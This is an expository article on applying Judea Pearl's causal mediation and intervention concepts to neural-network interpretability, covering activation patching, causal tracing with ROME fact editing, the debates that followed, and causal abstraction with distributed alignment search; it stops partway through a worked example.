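# Pearl's interventions and mediation in neural network interpretability

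## Pearl's direct and indirect effects, and their first use inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers can read every number inside the network, but a language model computes many thousands of intermediate values for even a short sentence, and a list of them explains very little. Since about 2020, a growing part of the field has therefore run experiments in which researchers overwrite one of these values while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

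The theory behind such experiments comes largely from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pearl defined precisely what it means to set a variable by hand, and showed how to divide an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Researchers have applied these ideas to neural networks under several names, including causal mediation analysis, causal tracing, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing. Causal mediation analysis came first, in a 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019.

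### A network as a causal model

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For every token, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. An MLP layer, or feedforward layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, so later layers receive the new results along with what was there before. At the end, the network converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is any value the network computes along the way, and a neuron is a single entry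 in one of these vectors. GPT-2 small, the version that matters most here, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

A structural causal model, in Pearl's sense, is a set of variables together with a function for each that computes it from its direct causes. Some variables, the exogenous ones, get their values from outside the model. One run of a network from input to output (a forward pass) fits this description without any forcing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) has a small example: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. The input is the only exogenous variable. Nothing inside is random, so the same input under the same intervention gives the same result every time. (A chatbot may pick its next word by chance, but the input fixes the probabilities it picks from.)

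An epidemiologist has to argue for every arrow in a causal diagram, but engineers specify a neural network's diagram themselves, and training sets its weights. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the network's computation graph is already a full causal graph of its behaviour. That graph is far too large to read, so researchers have to find the few parts that matter for a given behaviour.

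### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) illustrates them with a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, a researcher asks whether certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses. At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites those activations and asks whether refusals become more or less frequent. At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes a single prompt where the model complied and asks whether it would have refused if the activations had been different.

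Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), which means setting X to x regardless of its usual causes. This differs from observing X = x. For example, a barometer that falls on its own is a sign of rain, but one whose needle has been pushed down is not. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: inferring the background conditions of the particular case from what actually happened (abduction), setting the variable to its new value (action), and recomputing the outcome with the background unchanged (prediction). Observations generally can't settle questions about interventions, and the results of interventions generally can't settle questions about counterfactuals.

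### Splitting an effect in two

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) contains the definitions that interpretability researchers later borrowed. Its running example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The problem is to determine how much of the patients' recovery comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

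Let X be the treatment, M the aspirin (the mediator) and Y the recovery. X changes from x₀, no drug, to x₁, drug. Write M(x₁) for the amount of aspirin a patient would take under treatment, and Y(x₀, M(x₁)) for the recovery of an untreated patient who takes that amount. With E for the average over patients, the definitions are:

Total effect: TE(x₀ → x₁) = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

Natural direct effect: NDE(x₀ → x₁) = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

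Natural indirect effect: NIE(x₀ → x₁) = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

For the direct effect, patients get the drug but keep the aspirin habits they had without it. A manufacturer would want to know this effect before changing the drug to stop it causing headaches. For the indirect effect, patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. These effects are called "natural" because each patient's own behaviour sets the level of the mediator, aspirin. An experimenter can also measure a "controlled" direct effect by giving everyone the same dose of aspirin, but the indirect effect has no controlled version, because there is no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct arrow from X to Y.

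The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose that M copies X and that Y is their product, so M = X and Y = X·M. When X goes from 0 to 1, M and Y do too, so the total effect is 1. Setting X to 1 while keeping M at 0 leaves Y at 0, so the natural direct effect is 0. Setting M to 1 while keeping X at 0 also leaves Y at 0, so the natural indirect effect is 0 too. Pearl describes such a case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug works for that patient only in the presence of aspirin.

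What always holds, as long as one measures effects as differences, is this identity:

TE(x₀ → x₁) = NDE(x₀ → x₁) − NIE(x₁ → x₀)

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change: X stays at its new value while M returns to its old one. In the example, Y then drops from 1 to 0, so the term is −1 and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. The identity holds because E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] occurs in both terms on the right and cancels. In a linear model, reversing a change flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In other models, the total effect generally differs from that sum by a remainder. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats this remainder as a separate quantity, the interaction between the mediator and everything that bypasses it. In the product example, the remainder accounts for the entire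 effect.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. Researchers can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Much of Pearl's paper discusses the assumptions under which comparing separate groups of patients can replace testing each patient both with and without treatment.

### The nurse and the man

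A neural network can be run on the same sentence with and without an edit, like testing the same patient with and without a drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) relies on this. It treats the sentence as the patient, the edit as the drug, and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin, the mediator that carries part of the drug's effect.

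Vig's group was criticizing the probing classifier, then a standard tool for looking inside language models. To probe a network, a researcher records its activations and trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it, and the classifier may have learned the task by itself. Later work supported these concerns. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which probes read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier transformer, with over 97% accuracy, yet removing the information that such probes exploit barely changed how well BERT predicted words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a probe for sentiment worked to a degree even on a BERT with random weights. Other researchers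 had already intervened inside networks a year or two before Vig's 2020 study, forcing single neurons on or off in image generators, but Mueller and colleagues credit that study with making the approach popular.

The worked example starts from the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%. The measure of bias is the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", about 0.14 here, where 1 would mean no preference. When the experimenters replace "nurse" with "man", "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They divide by the starting ratio because it varies widely from sentence to sentence.

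The total effect measures how strongly the edit changes the model's choice of pronoun. Stereotype is only part of that, so calling the number bias can be misleading. A model with no pronoun preference after "nurse" would start from a ratio of 1 and still score about 12, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man".

To find the indirect effect through one neuron, the experimenters run the model on the "man" sentence and record the neuron's value at that word. They then run it on the "nurse" sentence, replace the same neuron's value at "nurse" with the recorded one, and let the rest of the computation run. Any resulting shift in the he/she ratio has passed through that neuron. To find the direct effect, they run the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. Copying an activation from one run into another is now called activation patching, and it is the field's basic operation.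 Geiger and colleagues also introduced it in 2020, as the interchange intervention, and Meng and colleagues later used the indirect effect to look for where GPT-2 stores facts.

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates filled with 169 professions, for a total of 2,873 sentences. The attention-head experiments used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model assigns probabilities to two continuations, "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming", which implies the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is the set of attention weights that a head computes from the pronoun.

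### What the 2020 study found

On the profession sentences, the total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect on these sentences comes from training. The difference is much smaller on the pronoun sentences. On Winobias, the total effect was 0.25 in the trained model and 0.07 in the random one, and on Winogender it was 0.10 and 0.05.

The effects were concentrated in a small share of heads and neurons. When Vig and colleagues added heads one at a time, always taking the one that raised the indirect effect most, 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching them all. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, 4% were enough, most of them in the word embeddings and the first layer. The other 134 heads still have effects. Some raise the indirect effect and many lower it, so a well-chosen few can match the full set.

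The separate effects of all heads summed to within about 11% of the effect of patching them together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while patching them together had an effect of 112.3. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that neurons work in synergy, but some of it could come from measuring in ratios. If 400 neurons each independently raised the he/she ratio by 1%, their separate effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by more than 50.

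The direct and indirect effects of heads also roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the authors because transformers are far from linear. They proved that the sum holds under a no-interaction condition, which requires that patching a head's "he" value into the "she" run adds as much to the bias measure as patching its "she" value into the "he" run takes away. In a plot of these two amounts for every head and example, the points fell near a line of slope 1.04, though with a fair amount of scatter (R² = 0.78).

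Vaidyanathan and colleagues later explained why the condition came so close to holding. They showed that the interaction cannot exceed a bound that grows with how far the edit moves the head's activation and how far it moves everything that bypasses the head. Changing one pronoun moves both only a little, so the bound is small. With less similar prompts, the condition no longer comes close to holding. In a task where GPT-2 small must finish a sentence with the right one of two names, they paired each prompt with one containing unrelated names. Patching the good value of head 9 in layer 9 into the bad run raised the score for the right name, relative to the wrong one, by 2.58, while patching the bad value into the good run lowered it by only 0.29. The head ranks first in importance by the first test and twelfth by the second. Researchers report both quantities as "the indirect effect", although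 only the patch into the baseline run matches Pearl's definition. Even on the gender-bias task, the two rankings of heads agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.60.

Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 predict text in sequence, showed the same concentration in a few heads. Results were mixed for masked models such as BERT, which fill in blanks. These models have no single obvious way to assign a probability to a continuation of several words, so Vig and colleagues tried six. In a large version of BERT, the concentration appeared under one scoring scheme but not under another.

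### Which claims a patched run supports

Vig and colleagues wrote that they could obtain a model's output under "any conceivable interventions" on the same input, whereas a drug trial cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time. This is true, and it is the main reason causal methods work so well on neural networks. Joshi and colleagues do not dispute it, but they object to how researchers draw conclusions from patched runs.

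When patching a set of heads changes a behaviour, the experiment shows that intervening on those heads is sufficient to shift the output, on average, over the prompts tried. It doesn't show that the behaviour would disappear without them or that no other set would serve as well, though papers often imply both by calling the set "the mechanism" for the behaviour. Another set of heads may do the same job, or take over when the first set fails. Patching in both directions, as in the example of head 9, helps test whether the set is necessary, but it doesn't rule out other sets.

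To see how common such overreach is, the group collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its method. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. This figure is uncertain because a language model did the main annotation, and when seven models repeated it, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Excluding phrases that may be conventional, such as "the circuit", lowers the main figure to 47%. The study measured only wording and did not assess whether the findings are right.

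Joshi and colleagues go further on counterfactuals, but their case there is weaker. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if the activation in layer 5 had taken the value it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary patching performs only the action step of Pearl's recipe and lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. But the network is itself a structural model, and its only exogenous variable is the input, which the experimenter already knows. Nothing is left to infer by abduction, and the rest of the patched run is the prediction. The patched output therefore seems to be the counterfactual answer when the question is about one run of one network. They list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. They also classify interchange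 interventions inconsistently. Their checklist for practitioners counts these interventions as counterfactual evidence, while an appendix denies that they follow the three steps.

Patching alone is not enough to tell what would have happened if a neuron's activation had changed through the network's normal computation, because a patched activation can put the network into a state that no input would produce. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) addresses this counterfactual question by changing the input and running the unchanged network on it, so that the neuron and everything around it change together.

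Joshi and colleagues' strongest argument is about generalisation, and being able to run any intervention does not answer it. Running every possible intervention on one sentence gives complete knowledge about that sentence, but whether the result carries over to other sentences has to be argued or tested. Causal inference studies this problem under the name of transportability. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behaviour) that become unreliable on unfamiliar prompts.

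In their 2020 study, before measuring the heads, Vig and colleagues dropped the Winobias sentences on which the edit had a negative total effect, and then the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences, and the finding that 10 heads match all 144 comes from those 87. Their average total effect was 0.25, compared with 0.12 for all 160 sentences.

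## Causal tracing: locating and editing facts in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues had used the indirect effect to find the parts of GPT-2 that carry a gender bias. Two years later, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it to look for where the model stores a fact, such as the city the Space Needle is in, and called the method causal tracing. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights at the location they found, to test whether the model's outputs would place the Space Needle in Paris. They did, but researchers have argued since 2023 about whether the successful edit confirms that causal tracing found the right location.

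### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version, completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the experimenters record every hidden state, meaning the residual stream's vector at each token after each layer. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the input vectors) of the tokens in "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject and makes "Seattle" unlikely. In the third run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one hidden state to its clean value and recompute everything that depends on it.

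Write o for the correct answer, P for its probability in the clean run, P* for the corrupted run, and P*,h for the corrupted run with state h restored. Then:

Total effect: TE = P[o] − P*[o]

Indirect effect: IE = P*,h[o] − P*[o]

These are Pearl's definitions with the noised prompt as x₀ and the clean prompt as x₁. Unlike Vig's group, Meng and colleagues measure plain differences in probability, and their x₀ does not correspond to any text. They left out the direct effect because they found it noisy and uninformative.

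The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, almost half. These shares can't be added across states, because the layer-15 state feeds the layer-16 state and much of the same effect passes through both. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the prediction is computed from them. The new finding was the early site, in the middle of the network and several words before the answer.

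The group then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention.

A restored state can affect the output through later MLP layers at the same token or through paths that bypass them. To separate the two, Meng and colleagues restored the states again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. This measures what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths, here the ones that avoid those MLP layers. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low states therefore seem to act through the middle MLP layers, whose contribution is already present in the higher states. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference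 between lower and higher layers.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

From these traces, the group proposed that a middle MLP layer receives a vector identifying the subject and outputs properties of that subject. In this account, the outputs of several such layers add up in the residual stream, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The group also guessed that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well.

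Their second test of this hypothesis was an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. An MLP layer turns its input into an intermediate vector k, the key, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get its output v, the value. ROME treats W as a memory that returns v when given k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first computes a key k* for the subject, averaging the intermediate vector at the subject's last token over texts with different openings. It then searches for a value v* that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the layer's output, without much changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights:

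Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer usually receives. When Ŵ is multiplied by k*, the denominator cancels and leaves Wk* + v* − Wk* = v*, so the edited layer returns the new value for k*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. Of all the updates that map k* to v*, this one changes the outputs for the usual keys least overall. It is called "rank one" because it is a column times a row.

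Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. A good edit should still hold when the prompt is paraphrased, and it should not change what the model says about similar subjects. In 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL, ROME met both criteria, while each of the seven other editing methods they tried failed at least one. On GPT-J, a larger model, ordinary fine-tuning inserted every fact, but the edited model got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician in new contexts. It still called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

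Meng et al. also ran ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the traces peak. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Fact by fact, the agreement disappears

That agreement is between averages, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether it also holds for individual facts. If a trace shows where a particular fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at layers where its trace is strong.

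They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, they ran ROME at nine layers and recorded the rewrite score, which is the new answer's gain in probability as a share of the largest possible gain. They compared this score with the share of the true answer's lost probability that came back when they restored five MLP layers around the edited layer.

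The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most layers. Many traces peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still worked. In a regression, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

The ROME figures alone would be weak evidence. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with fine-tuning in place of ROME, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact. Across the other editing tasks, the tracing effect explained at most a further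 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most in a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit has to produce the true answer from a noised subject.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that the residual stream gathers information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng's group had guessed something similar about the middle layers. If that guess is right, a trace could locate a fact correctly without helping to choose which of those layers to edit. Hase and colleagues find their own explanation surprising because shuffling a transformer's layers usually does great damage, though Meng's group had cited a study that found it does little.

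The result refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, but it does not invalidate the traces themselves. Restoring the state at the last subject token brings the answer back, so this state carries information about the subject that later layers can use. Hase and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that editing at the last subject token works better on average than editing at other tokens.

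Part of the problem is that tracing intervenes on activations, while editing changes weights. The state after layer 15 may contain "Seattle" because an MLP at layer 15 retrieved it, or because an MLP at layer 5 did and the next ten layers preserved it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) make this a general objection to activation patching in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. Overwriting a state also overwrites everything earlier layers have written there, so the experiment can't distinguish retrieving a fact from preserving one retrieved earlier.

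### Does the right location help at all?

Meng's group had treated a successful edit as evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. A standard method picks the 16 heads from which a probe can best tell true answers from false ones, and shifts their activations. With this method, editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen 16, and about as well as training all the heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were enough on their own.

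So an edit's success is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Meng's group had a better argument, because they compared edits across layers and tokens and found a peak in success. But edits to random heads in Alpaca also looked worse until someone optimised them, and the peak for ROME may likewise reflect where ROME works well rather than where the model stores the fact.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, drew a different conclusion from Hase's result. They agreed that edits placed by causal tracing often do no better than updating the whole model, but argued that this is because scoring components by their effect on the final output tends to favour the parts that extract and format an answer over the parts that look it up. For CounterFact, they therefore first located the components that write the answer to the output, then traced which MLP layers feed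 them. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning only these lookup layers gave edits that held up better when they asked multiple-choice questions and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts to try to recover the rest.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, removed the uncertainty about location by planting facts in known weights. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal data, dividing the people into groups and letting the data for each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Current methods for removing knowledge mostly missed those weights, even when the models stopped giving the answers, and attacks could bring the data back. When the experimenters applied a simple method to the correct weights, the removal was strong and lasted. Location can therefore matter a great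 deal, at least for erasing facts, but the experiment doesn't show whether facts learned in ordinary training have such definite locations.

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, with mixed results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the traced layers with editing the last three. The traced layers scored higher on four of five measures, mostly by less than half a point. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several passes instead of writing left to right. Across layers, average tracing effect was strongly correlated with average edit success in one model (rank correlation 0.98) but much less so in another (0.33), and they ended up choosing the layers by trying edits directly.

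Causal traces of a single fact may not be stable. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how they worded the prompt. They tried only a handful of prompts, but this variation is a problem for a method that picks one layer per fact.

### Noise or another prompt

An indirect effect is always relative to a baseline x₀, and Gaussian noise is only one choice. Vig's group had swapped one word for another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The MLP effect in GPT-2 XL had its familiar peak around layer 16 under noise, but the peak hardly stood out when subjects were swapped. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times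 higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

One possible reason is that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in the task where GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct the copying heads' attention recovered the full preference for the right name after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

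Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped prompts where possible, though they do not call the noise results illusory, and swapping gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. The two baselines also measure different things, because noise removes all information about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while a swap removes only what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

Two other choices somewhat inflate the original results. Restoring ten MLP layers together gave a peak 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, and restoring single layers gave only a weak peak. Measuring effects in probability also gives more weight to the last subject token. With swapped prompts, that token's effects were 4.33 times those of the middle subject tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers.

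### Restoring or corrupting

Causal tracing restores clean states in a corrupted run. An experimenter can also put a corrupted state into a clean run. The two tests can give opposite answers in a network with two components, A and B, that are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If either component suffices, the output is 1 when at least one of them is 1. If both are needed, the output is 1 only when both are 1.

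| | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Both are needed | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |

In the first row, corrupting A suggests it does nothing, while restoring A suggests it does everything. The second row shows the reverse. Causal tracing only restores states, so it finds those that are sufficient on their own and can miss those that work only together.

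Both patterns seem to occur in real models. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on invented film facts, then copied the new weights into the original models at chosen tokens only. The models had two routes to a new fact, one at the actor's name and one at the last token before the answer. Whether one route was enough or both were necessary depended on the model and the sentence. The first row of the table seems to describe the head in GPT-2 small that had a much larger effect when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored it than when they corrupted it.

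Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the first row to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. Without one of the throws, the bottle still breaks, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle had she missed. Language models have similar backups, called backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a task. Mueller writes that removing one component at a time would find the main component and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, the output doesn't change and the test misses the main component too.

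It is uncertain how often this happens. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown fully redundant, simultaneous causes in a large language model, where contributions usually add up and each has some detectable effect. Mueller also suggests that missed causes may partly explain why the locations found by causal tracing are poor places to edit.

The recommended testing in both directions handles the two cases in the table, but not every case. Suppose any two of three components are enough to produce the output. Corrupting one in the clean run leaves two, so the output survives. Restoring one in the corrupted run gives only one, so the output stays at 0. Neither test detects any of the three components, and their effect appears only when two are changed at once. Trying every combination is impossible in a network with thousands of components, so Mueller suggests a greedy search like the one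 Vig's group used for attention heads. But a greedy search that starts from single components would fail here, because changing any one of them has no effect.

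## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Causal tracing shows how much a hidden state matters to the answer, but not what the state contains or what later layers do with it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) presents a method for testing which variable of an algorithm an activation carries. The method starts with an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and pairs each of the algorithm's variables with a location in the network. It then tests whether changing the activation at that location has the same effect as changing the variable.

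### An addition example

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm and the network both output 6. On a second input, (4, 5, 6), S equals 9. Setting S to 9 while running the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) changes its output to 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether the network does the same, the experimenter patches the activation at the chosen location from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3).

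Unlike the patches in causal tracing, this interchange intervention has an exact predicted output, which is 12 if the hypothesis is correct. If the location carried only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it carried the whole sum, the output would be 15. The patch has a large effect in all three cases, but only 12 agrees with the algorithm. The hypothesis also allows the activation to vary with z, as long as later layers don't use that information.

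If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, and another location passes the same test for z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm and τ for the map that translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. For every input x and every intervention i that has a translation:

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

For a network to implement an algorithm, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this condition for every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. IIA is hard to interpret without a chance level, because a patch with no effect still counts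 as correct whenever the predicted answer stays the same.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that this theory gives the whole field a common language. They describe causal mediation analysis as a test of whether a chain of three variables (input, mediator, output) abstracts the network, and they translate causal tracing, causal scrubbing, ablation, steering and several other methods in similar ways. These translations show that some experiments assume little. A three-variable chain specifies that the input affects the output through the mediator, but not what the mediator computes. Most criticism of causal abstraction is about which maps τ to allow, which a common language does not settle.

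### Does BERT reason up the tree?

The 2021 experiment used a language-inference task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread", come from templates full of quantifiers and negations. The algorithm that labels each pair works up a tree, comparing matching words and then combining the results into relations between phrases and finally between the sentences. A fine-tuned BERT reached 88.5% test accuracy, while a BiLSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT did well because it had learned something like this algorithm.

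For each phrase relation, they wrote a simplified algorithm with that relation as its only intermediate variable. They sampled 1,000 examples and, at each candidate location, swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs. Since they didn't expect the algorithm to fit every example, they looked for the largest subset in which every swap, in both directions, gave the output the algorithm predicted. At least one swap in the subset had to change the answer.

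For almost every relation, the algorithm fitted BERT on a substantial subset of inputs, while the subsets for the BiLSTM were much smaller. The relation between the two object phrases could be decoded with probes at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that the network used it at only a few, the best of them in BERT's fourth layer.

The paper concludes that BERT "partially realizes" the tree, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Each test covers one variable, so none shows that BERT runs the whole algorithm. The best location and subset were also chosen after the results were known.

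### Swapping directions instead of neurons

The 2021 method assumes that a variable sits in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail in a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q":

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

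Suppose the network receives p = 0 and q = 1. Replacing p with its value from an input where both are 1 should change the output to "true". But copying h₁ from that input makes the hidden activations sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which still gives "false", because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees and so each neuron mixes p with q. If the experimenter instead rotates both hidden vectors back, copies the first coordinate across and rotates the result forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

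Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It rotates the activations from both runs, copies some coordinates from one to the other, rotates back and lets the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. Swapping one rotated coordinate replaces the part of the activation along one direction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a later version that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

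With DAS, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA on a small network that decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), using variables for the two inner equalities. They also reached 100% on a language model, using a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the language model's representation could be split into two parts, one for each word, so the model may not yet have worked out the relation at that location. The equality network's representation could not be split this way. A perfect IIA is therefore possible whether an activation encodes a relation or only the information needed to work it out.

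### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A method that searches for any direction with the right effect on the output may find one the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a minimal example. A network copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2·h₂ + h₃

The neuron h₃ carries the signal. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would affect it, but h₂ is 0 on every input. Suppose we patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ unchanged. With x = 1 and a source input x′ = 5, the two hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference along v is 4/√2, and adding that much of v to the first state gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. In general, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is exactly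 x′. The patch changes the output because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and patching along v adds half of that difference to h₂.

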